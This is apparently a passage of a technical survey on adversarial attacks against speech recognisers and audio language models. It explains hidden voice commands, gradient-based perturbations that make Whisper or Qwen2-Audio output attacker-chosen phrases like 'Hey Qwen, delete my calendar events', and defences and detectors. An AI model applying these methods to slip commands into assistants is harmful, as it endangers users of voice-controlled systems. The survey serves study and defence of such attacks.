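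The researchers had much more success when they stopped trying to match the features of a real recording. Sphinx represents each phone as a short sequence of states, and each state accepts a range of feature values. The new program started from the phones of the chosen phrase and looked for any audio that would take the model through the right states. It also used as few frames as possible for each phone, typically four, compared with about a dozen in normal speech. The model is less sensitive than people are to how long each state lasts. Both changes rely mainly on the tolerance of the acoustic model and very little on the front end.

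The sounds worked as files but did not work through a loudspeaker at first, partly because they contained spikes that a loudspeaker cannot reproduce. The researchers penalised the spikes and had the program play each attempt, record it and correct the difference. After 32 hours this produced one command, "okay google, take a picture", in 101 frames, or about one second of sound at the usual 100 frames per second. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 plays from half a metre away.

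Workers made 377 attempts to transcribe commands of this kind, and only one had the right meaning, compared with 74 per cent of attempts for natural speech. Three quarters of the transcriptions shared no words with the command. When the researchers placed a hidden command between two normal sentences, only 24 per cent of workers tried to transcribe it.

People can get some meaning from these sounds, although these figures are often taken to show otherwise. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) made new sounds with the same white-box method and ran five experiments, each with 100 participants, using easier tasks than transcription. In all five, participants did better than chance. The tasks included telling hidden speech from closely matched sounds without speech, supplying the missing last word of a familiar saying, such as the one about crying over spilled milk, and solving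 simple sums. Noticing that a strange noise contains speech may be enough to warn someone standing near a phone.

### Four changes that need no model

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, went back to the front end. They altered commands in four ways, alone or in combination:

- Time-domain inversion reverses short stretches of the waveform.
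- Random phase generation keeps the strength of each frequency and replaces its phase with a random one.
- High-frequency addition puts loud tones above the range that recognisers keep, so that people hear them over the speech and the recogniser does not receive them.
- Time scaling speeds the command up as far as the recogniser will tolerate.

Reversal and random phases work because the spectrogram discards phase, and the added tones work because a filter removes them before the spectrogram is computed. Speeding up a command, however, changes the features, so it works only if the model can recognise fast speech.

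The team tested ten speech recognisers and two services that identify speakers, and seven of the twelve were commercial. They reported that at least one altered version of every phrase they tried worked on each system. They generated about 20,000 working sounds and needed fewer than ten queries to produce one for each commercial service. They tested most recognisers with the same four commands, such as "open the door". Intel's version of DeepSpeech could not interpret those commands, so the researchers used four phrases from its training data instead.

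For seven of the recognisers, they also played the most distorted successful sounds through a loudspeaker about 30 centimetres from a microphone:

| Recogniser | Sounds transcribed correctly over the air |
|---|---|
| Bing Speech | 4 of 4 |
| Google Speech | 4 of 4 |
| Houndify | 3 of 4 |
| IBM Speech | 3 of 4 |
| Mozilla DeepSpeech | 15 of 15 |
| Kaldi, neural version | 4 of 4 |
| Wit.ai | 2 of 4 |

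Kaldi, an open-source toolkit, transcribed none of the sounds that the team tried first, and the figure in its row seems to refer to less distorted replacements.

The many-to-one nature of the Fourier magnitude can't fully explain these results, although Abdullah and colleagues attribute them to it. The identity for reversed frames holds only when the reversed stretch is exactly the frame that the recogniser analyses. Their shortest successful stretches lasted between 1 and 3.4 milliseconds, far less than a frame, and did not have to line up with the frames. Randomising the phases, which requires the attacker to know how the recogniser divides the sound into frames, worked less well. Shorter stretches distorted the sound more, and none below 1 millisecond worked on any system. This would be expected if reversal blurs the spectrogram and the models still transcribe the speech correctly until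 the blur gets too wide.

The paper also contains no listening test, so it does not establish how much people could understand. The team argued that online workers differ too much in hearing, language and equipment for such a test to be meaningful, and relied on published research about hearing instead.

### Searching for a match

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KenKu*, replaced manual adjustment with optimisation. Given a spoken command $y$, their program looks for a sound $x'$ that minimises

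$$\lVert \mathrm{MFCC}(x') - \mathrm{MFCC}(y)\rVert_2 \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert x' - y\rVert_2$$

The first term keeps the features close to those of the command. The second rewards a waveform that is far from the command's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The attacker can calculate both terms without access to the recogniser, and needs the recogniser only to choose $\lambda$ and test the results.

The second term is the weak point, because a waveform can be far from the original and still sound the same. Turning the command's waveform upside down leaves its features unchanged, but the difference between the two waveforms has twice the command's amplitude. This gives an SNR of −6.0 decibels on the measure that Wu and colleagues use for these sounds. They count lower values as better, so the upside-down copy, a perfectly clear command, would score better than KenKu's own sounds, which averaged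 −4.0.

Their listening test is more informative, partly because they repeated the earlier methods alongside their own. They used ten commands per method and collected 50 responses to each sound. In a separate test, they played the sounds from a laptop to Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa on an iPhone and counted a command as successful if it worked within three attempts.

| Method | Understood on first hearing | Understood within two hearings | Worked on assistants at 10 cm | Worked on assistants at 1 m |
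|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs and back | 59.8% | 80.4% | 100% | 30% |
| Reversed stretches | 46.4% | 71.0% | 63.3% | 20% |
| KenKu | 46.0% | 69.8% | 100% | 26.7% |

All three methods also worked for every command on five cloud services when the researchers supplied audio files. But nearly half of listeners understood even the best-disguised sounds the first time they heard them, so the commands were only partly hidden. KenKu disguised commands as well as the 2019 method did and was more reliable over the air, which is a smaller advance than one would expect from the SNR figures.

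KenKu can also hide a command in a song. It adds a small perturbation that brings the altered song's features closer to those of the command. Again, all ten commands worked on all five cloud services, but only 3.2 per cent of listeners made out the command within two hearings. Forty-four per cent thought the altered songs were normal music, compared with 83.2 per cent for unaltered songs. Over the air, the success rate was 60 per cent at 10 centimetres and 16.7 per cent at one metre.

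The average SNR was 12 decibels, so the perturbation had about a sixteenth of the song's energy. That is far too little to cancel the loud passages of the song, whose features must therefore have remained. The services evidently accepted a rather loose match, and the attack owed something to the models as well as to the front end. (Attacks that use a model's gradients to write a phrase into a song exploit the model directly.)

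### Removing what only the machine needs

Speech also contains faint sounds that recognisers need but people can do without. In *Hear “No Evil”, See “Kenansville”*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) used this to make recognisers fail on speech that people still understand. In the title's example, a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida. They intended the attack for dissidents whose government transcribes phone calls in bulk. It is untargeted, meaning the attacker does not choose which words the recogniser outputs.

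The program takes the Fourier transform of a word or a single speech sound, deletes every component below a threshold, turns the rest back into sound and submits it to the recogniser. If the transcript is still correct, the program raises the threshold. Otherwise, it lowers the threshold to preserve sound quality. This process needs fewer than 15 queries.

The features do change here, and the logarithm exaggerates the change. A mel band 40 decibels below the loudest one in the recording holds a ten-thousandth as much energy, so emptying it hardly alters the total energy. In Whisper's features, though, its value would drop from the middle of the available range to the floor, 80 decibels below the loudest band.

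The researchers reported error rates of up to 100 per cent, with vowels the most vulnerable, and found that the attack survived a mobile phone connection. They also reported no significant difference in how well people understood the altered speech. Average accuracy was 90 per cent for altered speech and 98 per cent for unaltered speech (p = 0.024). The difference missed significance only because the team had set a threshold of 0.01 instead of the more common 0.05.

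Other groups have found the attack weaker. In *DistriBlock* (2023), only the strongest of three settings, with an SNR parameter of 10 decibels, posed a real threat. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports no significant rise in errors at SNRs above 20 decibels, and people could easily hear the damage at lower SNRs. That study used clean recordings and suggests that those in the original work were of lower quality and already hard to transcribe.

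*Attacks as Defenses* (2022) describes a simple remedy in which quiet random noise refills the empty frequencies and undoes much of the effect, so an attacker has to distort the speech considerably more. Wang, Sun and Li (2023), in *Compensating Removed Frequency Components*, combined such noise with a filter that estimates each missing component from its neighbours. Their system, ACE, first estimates how much of the spectrum is missing, then sets the strength of the noise and the filter to match.

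Across eight results with DeepSpeech, ACE removed up to 87.9 per cent of the errors that the attack had caused. In that best case, measured in characters on one collection of recordings, the attack had raised the error rate from 37.5 to 70.5 per cent, and ACE brought it down to 41.5. In the worst case, measured in words on another collection, the attack had raised the error rate from 21.7 to 79.4 per cent, and ACE reduced it only to 56.8. ACE thus removed 39.2 per cent of the added errors, while noise alone removed 38.8 per cent.

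ACE worked better against attacks that processed each speech sound separately than against those that processed whole words. An attacker who knows about ACE can vary the number of deleted components from moment to moment, but Wang and colleagues still removed 82.3 per cent of the errors when that number changed every 80 milliseconds.

### Can a better model help?

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues concluded from their 2019 results that more robust models would not easily stop hidden commands, because the features are "virtually identical" with and without an attack. This would be true of any model if the features were exactly identical, but they are not. Reversing short stretches blurs them, and the 2016 commands lowered the phones' accuracy, which identical features could not have done.

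Abdullah and colleagues thought that Kaldi rejected their first over-the-air sounds because its training data contained too little noise. This suggests that training on noisier data may make a recogniser accept more hidden commands, though it should also make the recogniser harder to defeat by deleting faint components of a sound. To resist hidden commands, a system has to detect unusual sounds even when it can transcribe them.

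In 2016, Carlini and colleagues trained a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, to tell normal speech from commands made with their black-box method, using statistics of the audio. It caught 99.8 per cent of the hidden commands and wrongly rejected 0.2 per cent of the normal ones. On recordings of English in many accents, which it had not seen in training, it rejected 0.8 per cent. Abdullah and colleagues called such classifiers "impractical and brittle", partly because they would reject legitimate commands. These error rates don't support calling them impractical, at least for the speech in the test.

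The detector caught only 69.3 per cent of 51 commands from the white-box method, which it had not seen in training. Its 99.8 per cent figure therefore describes an attacker who uses the method that the defender expects. The result also doesn't show that the recogniser's own features reveal hidden commands, because the detector computed its statistics from the original audio. A detector can use information that the front end discards, so the 2019 argument doesn't apply to it even where the recogniser's features match.

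Training can also change which sounds a model confuses. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises 2023 experiments in which Feather and colleagues generated sounds that produced the same activity as a real word in a chosen layer of a word-recognition network. People could rarely identify sounds matched to the deep layers. The mismatch with human hearing therefore grows inside the network, after any fixed front end. Training on adversarial examples helped more than the other remedies the team tried on its vision and hearing models, but none eliminated the mismatch.

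### Current recognisers

All the attacks in this section were tested on older systems. Google's 2016 app, Sphinx and DeepSpeech belong to earlier generations, and even the KenKu tests on Siri and Alexa date from 2023. No one seems to have published a retest of these attacks on recognisers from 2025 or 2026.

Newer recognisers probably allow fewer changes that a listener can hear but that leave the features the same. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that neural networks can handle mel bands that overlap in content, so developers no longer need the cosine transform that produces MFCCs. For every 160 new samples, the number of directions in which the sound can change without altering the features falls from about 147 in Sphinx to 80 in the original Whisper and 32 in large-v3. Whisper's lowest bands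 are also narrow enough to show the pitch of many voices, so a command without pitch no longer yields the same features as the original. Whisper may still transcribe it correctly because its training data was so varied, but in that case the model produces the same words from different features.

Whispered speech also has no pitch, so it gives some idea of how current systems treat such sounds. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a comparison of dictation systems, reports that four of them, including those of Qwen and Zoom, left out between 26 and 32 per cent of whispered words. The others left out at most 3 per cent, and all handled normal speech well. Most of Qwen's omissions came from a separate speech detector that the researchers had placed in front of the recogniser. When they relaxed the detector's settings, the share of missing words fell from 32.2 to 5.7 per cent. Such a detector could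 also block a hidden command that sounds like a whisper before it reached the recogniser.

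## How is a chosen phrase written into existing audio?

A hidden voice command sounds strange and may make listeners suspicious. An attacker can avoid this by starting with a song or a spoken sentence and changing it so slightly that people hear nothing unusual, while the recogniser outputs the chosen phrase. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the change much as developers train the model, except that the program adjusts the recording instead of the parameters.

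By 2017 this worked well on image classifiers, but researchers who tried it on speech ran into trouble.

### Early attempts

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, attacked a network similar to DeepSpeech. They wanted to raise the word error rate itself, which has no useful gradient because it counts whole words and usually stays the same when the audio changes slightly. Their loss therefore multiplies WER by a factor that changes smoothly:

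$$\ell_H = \Pr_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big]\cdot \mathrm{WER}(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here $g$ is the network's score for a phrase, $y$ is the correct transcript, $\hat{y}$ is a competing phrase and $\gamma$ is a random number from a normal distribution. As the score of $\hat{y}$ rises above that of $y$, the probability approaches 1. Quiet perturbations made with this loss caused 2.3 times the word error rate of those made with the CTC loss. In a listening test, about 100 people could tell only 54 per cent of the altered recordings from the originals, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

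Cisse and colleagues had difficulty choosing the output. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", they aimed for "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded unlike the original, the transcript was wrong but did not necessarily resemble the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognisers than on vision systems.

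In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used a genetic algorithm because gradient methods need a derivative for every step between the audio and the output, and they believed that the spectrogram and MFCC steps had none. The genetic algorithm needs only the recogniser's output probabilities. It starts with many copies of a recording, each with random noise in the eight least significant bits of some samples. It then combines pairs of copies, favouring those for which the target word has the highest probability, and occasionally adds more noise. It repeats these steps up to 500 times.

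Their recogniser only had to tell apart a handful of one-word commands, such as "yes" and "stop". The team took 500 clips, each of one of ten words, and tried to make the recogniser label each clip as each of the other nine. They succeeded in 87 per cent of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds. When 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips, they chose the original word 89 per cent of the time and the target word 0.6 per cent.

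Picking one of ten words is far easier than producing a sentence letter by letter. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* reports a test of the same search on seven full recognisers, with the easier aim of causing any error. Even at an SNR of 20 decibels, the search raised the word error rate by only 7 to 20 percentage points.

### How the gradient reaches the waveform

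The front end has a gradient. Developers don't need it for training because the features enter the network as fixed inputs. This may be why the gradient seemed to be missing. Deriving it takes only a few lines for a log-mel front end that uses energies, as Whisper's does.

Ordinary backpropagation through the network gives $g_m[b] = \partial \ell / \partial L_m[b]$, the effect on the loss of changing one cell of the log-mel spectrogram. Going back through the logarithm divides this by the energy in the band, and going back through the mel triangles distributes it over the frequency bins:

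$$G_m[k] = \sum_b H_b[k]\,\frac{g_m[b]}{S_m[b]}$$

The Fourier transform then links each bin to the samples of the frame:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_m[n]} = 2\,w[n]\sum_k G_m[k]\,|X_m[k]|\,\cos\left(\frac{2\pi kn}{N} + \varphi_m[k]\right)$$

where $\varphi_m[k]$ is the phase of $X_m[k]$. Since frames overlap, the program adds up the results from every frame that contains a given sample. MFCCs need one more weighted sum at the start, to go back through the cosine transform.

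The gradient is therefore itself a sound. It consists of the frequencies already in the frame, each with its existing phase and a new strength. Adding a wave in step with an existing one makes that frequency stronger, and subtracting it makes the frequency weaker. The spectrogram discards the phase, but this does not hinder the attacker, who has the recording and can compute the phase from it. Dividing by $S_m[b]$ also makes the gradient larger in quiet bands, where a little energy changes the logarithm most. (A band below the floor of the logarithm has a gradient of zero, so complete digital silence gives the program no direction until it adds some noise.)

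### Any phrase in any recording

Carlini and Wagner used this gradient in 2018 to attack DeepSpeech. They wanted the quietest perturbation that produces exactly the target phrase $t$:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t$$

$C$ is the final transcript, and $\mathrm{dB}_x$ is the peak level of the perturbation relative to the speech. Gradient descent can't solve the problem in this form, because the transcript jumps from one string to another and the condition doesn't show whether a small change brings the audio closer to the target. The CTC loss does show this, because it falls steadily as the target phrase becomes more probable.

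The peak measure also causes trouble. It depends on a single sample, and once the program reduces that sample, another becomes the loudest, so the optimisation tends to go back and forth. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimised the energy of the perturbation and put a cap on its peak:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell_{\mathrm{CTC}}(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

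The cap $\tau$ starts high, which makes the target easy to reach. After each success, the program lowers the cap and continues from the current perturbation, until it can no longer find a solution. It adjusts all the samples of the recording together, whereas the white-box attack of 2016 built its commands one frame at a time.

The researchers took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong phrases at random for each. They counted only exact matches, and every attempt succeeded. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below that of the speech, or 2.8 per cent of its amplitude. In the abstract, the researchers call the altered audio "over 99.9% similar" to the original. This is presumably the same figure expressed as energy, since 2.8 per cent squared is 0.08 per cent.

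The level of the perturbation varied widely, however, with a 95 per cent interval from −45 to −15 decibels. At −15 decibels, the peak of the perturbation is 18 per cent of the peak of the speech. Each extra character in the target phrase raised the level by about 0.1 decibels, while longer recordings made the attack easier. One attack took about an hour on a graphics card of the time, but running ten at once reduced the average to a few minutes each.

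### A second loss for a fixed alignment

Using the CTC loss makes the perturbation louder than necessary. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter still needs to change, but the loss also falls when the network becomes more certain of the "A", so the program makes the perturbation louder to increase that certainty too.

Carlini and Wagner's second loss ignores letters that are already right. For frame $i$ with target symbol $\pi_i$, and with $z_i(s)$ for the network's score for symbol $s$, it is

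$$\ell_i = \max\Big(\max_{s \neq \pi_i} z_i(s) - z_i(\pi_i),\; 0\Big)$$

This drops to zero as soon as the target symbol has the highest score. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would push the target symbol down, but its text describes the version given here.)

The second loss requires a target symbol for every frame, and a phrase can be aligned with the frames in millions of ways. Trying them all would take too long, so the program first runs the attack with the CTC loss and records the most probable symbol in each frame of the result. It then keeps that alignment fixed and continues from the same perturbation with the second loss. Each frame has its own weight because some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest.

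This lowered the mean from −31 to −38 decibels, less than half the amplitude, but the result is only guaranteed to work with greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but didn't match it exactly. This makes sense because the second loss stops once each target symbol scores slightly higher than any other symbol in its frame, which is not enough for beam search.

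The same method works with other recordings and targets:

| Task | Mean peak level | Share of the original's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, CTC loss | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Chosen phrase, fixed alignment, greedy decoding | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Text at 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Phrase in classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Empty transcript | below −45 dB | below 0.6% |

DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second. At that rate, every frame has to produce its own character, so there is only one possible alignment and the attacker can't choose an easier one. For music, the researchers used five-second clips without speech and ran the optimisation for four times as many steps as for speech. They describe the distortion as slightly larger than for speech, but the difference was 11 decibels, a factor of 3.5 in amplitude.

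An empty transcript is the easiest target because any mixture of blanks and spaces will do. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the program can silence those it doesn't need and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. With a short recording, it has to create new characters.

These perturbations were also fragile. Random noise too weak to affect normal recognition stopped the recogniser from outputting the target phrase. The researchers could make the phrase survive such noise by making the perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and survive MP3 compression by making it about 15 decibels louder. None of their audio still produced the target phrase when played through a loudspeaker.

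### Why a single step fails

On images, an attacker often needs only one step. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, t)\big)$$

This works if the network is nearly linear around the image, so that the loss keeps falling at about the same rate along that direction. Carlini and Wagner tested this on DeepSpeech by tracking the loss in the direction of the gradient sign and towards an altered recording they knew would work. The loss at first fell faster along the gradient sign but soon levelled off, while along the other path it kept falling until it reached the target. In their example, the transcript matched the target phrase only once the CTC loss was below 10. A loss of 10 means the phrase has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, which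 can still be higher than that of any other phrase.

A single gradient step failed to produce the chosen phrase, though it was enough to cause some error in the transcript. The iterative method caused such errors with less distortion. The failure is specific to targeted attacks, where many frames have to change in a coordinated way. The researchers blame the nonlinear steps in computing MFCCs and the many rounds of the recurrent network, but the experiment does not separate the two. The best direction changes after each small step, so the program has to compute the gradient again.

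### From recurrent networks to transformers

DeepSpeech is a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and keeps a running summary of the earlier ones. Most later recognisers are transformers, in which every time step can use information from all the others. Transformers make fewer mistakes on ordinary speech, but Carlini and Wagner's attack works better on them.

*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* compares seven models on 100 recordings each. The targeted attack always succeeded against two transformers and three versions of wav2vec 2.0, with average SNRs between 32 and 40 decibels. Against two recurrent models it succeeded in 66 and 91 per cent of cases, with far louder noise (SNRs of 14 and 23 decibels). Wav2vec 2.0 has no fixed spectrogram, so the attack does not depend on one. Untargeted attacks, however, were more effective against the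 recurrent models, and the researchers could not explain why.

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) found similar results in a larger test, *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, which made 300 altered recordings for each of twelve models. In one recording, "but you know more about that than i do sir" became "yes my dear watson i have solved the mystery". The attack succeeded in 100 per cent of cases on all three transformers, which first output the target after about 20 steps on average. The most resistant model, an encoder-decoder network, took 479 steps and output the target in 74 per cent of cases.

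The twelve models were four architectures, each trained in three ways to test whether training on noisy speech also protects against computed noise. The team concluded that it does. The attack's success rate fell from 88 to 74 per cent for one encoder-decoder model and from 98 to 96 per cent for another, but it did not fall for the transformer or wav2vec 2.0, so the benefit is less general than the conclusion suggests.

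Pizzi and colleagues also measured the loudness of each perturbation in two ways. When the peak of the perturbation was 27 to 30 decibels below that of the speech, the average SNR over short frames was only 9 to 14 decibels. Pauses in the speech lower this average, but Carlini and Wagner's 2018 mean of −31 decibels probably still understates how loud their perturbations were.

### Whisper and the first token

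Whisper has no frame-by-frame alignment to attack, so Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, replaced the CTC loss with the loss used to train decoders like Whisper's. This loss adds up how improbable each target token is, given the audio and the target tokens before it. They kept the rest of the method, including the shrinking cap, but the attack had trouble fooling Whisper.

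The difficulty was mostly in the first token. For a target of $M$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_M$, with $h$ for the encoder's output, the researchers gave that token extra weight $\lambda$:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{M+\lambda}\Big[-(1+\lambda)\log P(t_1 \mid h) - \sum_{m=2}^{M} \log P(t_m \mid t_1, \dots, t_{m-1}, h)\Big]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 1, so that the first token counted double. They don't explain why this token is so hard to change, but the formula suggests a reason. Each later token is scored given the target tokens before it, so after "OK", the word "Google" is already plausible. The first token has no earlier target tokens to make it likely, and it must outscore the word that the person actually said. If it comes out wrong, the good scores of the later tokens also matter little, because in real decoding the model would never have the context that produced them.

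Olivier and Raj tried to make nine versions of Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 17 recordings of people reading audiobooks. For comparison, they attacked a transformer from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain. They also measured each model's word error rate with white noise as strong as the speech and, separately, with untargeted computed noise that had a ten-thousandth of the speech's energy.

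| Model | WER, clean | WER, white noise at 0 dB SNR | WER, computed noise at 40 dB SNR | Exact target phrase | Average SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 17 of 17 | 37 dB |
| Whisper tiny, English | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 16 of 17 | 41.3 dB |
| Whisper base, English | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 17 of 17 | 38.7 dB |
| Whisper small, English | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 14 of 17 | 40.0 dB |
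| Whisper medium, English | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 13 of 17 | 40.5 dB |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

The targeted success rate ranges from 53 to 100 per cent, but each model was tested on 17 recordings, so a single recording changes its rate by about 6 percentage points and differences between individual models mean little. Across the four sizes with both English-only and multilingual versions, the attack succeeded 60 times out of 68 on the English-only models and 47 out of 68 on the multilingual ones, which also needed louder noise. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may make a model somewhat harder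 to attack. They say they counted only attacks with an SNR above 30 decibels, but this can't be right for the medium and large multilingual models, whose average SNRs are below 30.

### Random noise and computed noise

For most versions of Whisper, computed noise caused about as many errors as white noise with 10,000 times its energy. Whisper's varied training data helped with white noise, where its small multilingual model made far fewer errors than SpeechBrain's somewhat smaller transformer. With computed noise, the two models' error rates were almost the same, at 61.5 and 63.2 per cent respectively.

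Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, made a more direct comparison by giving both kinds of noise the same maximum amplitude. They used 1,000 recordings, scaled so that the loudest sample of each was 1:

| Maximum amplitude of noise | Whisper base, random | Whisper base, computed | wav2vec 2.0, random | wav2vec 2.0, computed |
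|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 5.3% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 0.001 | 5.2% | 38.5% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.005 | 5.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 17.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 95.5% | 5.2% | 34.1% |

The percentages are word error rates. At each amplitude, standard sound-quality scores were similar for both kinds of noise, so loudness alone can't explain the errors.

Some arithmetic shows how the gap can be so large. For a very small perturbation, the change in the loss is approximately

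$$\Delta\ell \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x[n]}\,\delta[n]$$

With random noise, about half the terms are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel and the total grows only with the square root of $N$. An attacker can give every $\delta[n]$ the sign that makes its term positive, and then the total grows in proportion to $N$. For ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second, $N$ is 160,000. If the gradient's values follow a normal distribution, the attacker's noise changes the loss about 550 times as much as uniform random noise of the same maximum amplitude.

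The estimate holds only close to the original recording, and real gradients are less evenly spread. But it explains why a recogniser can transcribe speech on a noisy street and still fail when a faint hiss is added. Training on noisy recordings teaches a model to handle typical noise, which is almost never aligned with the gradient.

### Recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Carlini and Wagner's attack as a standard test. *TransferBreaker* (2026) includes it among the methods for measuring how robust recognisers are, using a loss suited to the model. Most new work on targeted attacks, though, has moved from altering one recording to making a sound that the attacker can reuse.

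In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, a speech LLM that combines the encoder of Whisper large-v3 with a language model. They computed noises of two or four seconds that made it output one of three phrases, such as "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events". Every noise worked in all ten runs, even with a maximum amplitude of 0.01. However, the noise was the model's only input, so it did not have to override any speech.

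Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, set themselves the harder task of overriding speech, and did so without using the gradients of the language model. They synthesised a spoken version of the target phrase and ran it through the encoder, which gives a vector $B_t$ for each time step. They then looked for one perturbation that turns the encoder's output $A_t$ for any recording towards these vectors:

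$$\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{\langle A_t, B_t\rangle}{\lVert A_t\rVert\,\lVert B_t\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the loss is zero when the vectors in every pair point the same way. The team tested perturbations with a maximum amplitude of 0.02 on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections that the team had not used for the optimisation. On average, the exact transcript was "Unlock the door" in 92.6 per cent of cases and "I will delete your data" in 91.5 per cent. "Hey Qwen" reached 72.8 per cent, counting alternative spellings such as "Quinn". Random noise of the same amplitude never produced any of these phrases. Since the language model receives the sound only through the encoder, an attacker who controls the encoder's output does not need the rest of the system. This matters because companies can build closed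 products on open encoders such as Whisper's.

*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) reports the most recent results on Whisper itself. They computed a sound of about a second for each model and placed it before the speech rather than over it. They used the same target sentence as Olivier and Raj and also gave extra weight to the first token. The transcript matched the target exactly for 83.9 per cent of test recordings with Whisper large-v3, 96.0 per cent with large-v3-turbo, and between 95 and 100 per cent with four smaller versions. It did so for 91.5 and 91.8 per cent with two models from Meta's Omnilingual ASR family that generate text one token at a time.

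These rates are mostly higher than those from 2022, although one sound had to work for every recording. This does not mean that Whisper has become easier to attack, because a sound that plays before the speech does not have to hide beneath it or cancel it. The sound only has to make the decoder output the target phrase and then the end-of-text token before transcribing any of the speech. A CTC recogniser would still output characters for the later frames. Liu and colleagues report no attacks of this kind on their CTC models, but they did make those models add a chosen phrase to the start of an otherwise normal transcript, with success rates from 94 to almost 100 per cent.

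All of these attacks need the parameters of at least the encoder. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), researchers used four untargeted methods to prepare audio on two CTC recognisers, then played it to Whisper small. In every configuration, the word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the 4 per cent for clean speech. Zhang and colleagues' audio did transfer to other systems, but their attack was also untargeted.

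## What happens when the attacker edits the spectrogram or other features directly?

The network in a recogniser receives only the features, so an attacker might edit those instead of the audio samples. A spectrogram is a grid of numbers, like an image, and the methods that fool image classifiers work on it almost unchanged. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) altered the spectrograms given to a network that sorts music into ten genres. Changes too small to see cut its accuracy from 76 to 12 per cent.

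In that test, the altered spectrogram went straight into the network. A phone or transcription service accepts only sound and computes the spectrogram itself. The attacker therefore needs a waveform that produces the altered spectrogram, and usually none exists.

### Why most grids belong to no sound

Three samples are enough to show the problem. Call them $a$, $b$ and $c$, and cut them into the frames $(a, b)$ and $(b, c)$, which share $b$. Without a window, the Fourier transform of two samples is just their sum and their difference, so the spectrogram has four magnitudes:

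$$\text{frame 1: } \big(|a+b|,\ |a-b|\big) \qquad \text{frame 2: } \big(|b+c|,\ |b-c|\big)$$

Suppose the attacker wants $(2, 0)$ followed by $(0, 0)$, a steady sound and then silence. In frame 1, the difference is zero, so $a$ and $b$ are equal, and since their sum is 2 or −2, $b$ must be 1 or −1. In frame 2, the sum and difference are both zero, so $b$ must be 0. Because $b$ cannot meet both conditions, no three samples can produce this spectrogram.

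Other requests fail in the same way. If frame 1 has the magnitudes $P$ and $Q$, then $|b|$ can only be $(P+Q)/2$ or $|P-Q|/2$. Frame 2 also allows only two values, and four magnitudes picked freely almost never give a match. Engineers call a spectrogram consistent if some waveform produces it. For a spectrogram $S$ that includes the phases, *DiffPhase* (2022) gives the test

$$S = \mathrm{STFT}\big(\mathrm{iSTFT}(S)\big)$$

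where STFT is the short-time Fourier transform and iSTFT converts its output back into sound. A consistent spectrogram survives the round trip unchanged. Le Roux, Ono and Sagayama (2008), in *Explicit consistency constraints for STFT spectrograms and their application to phase reconstruction*, worked out the conditions that the numbers in the grid have to meet.

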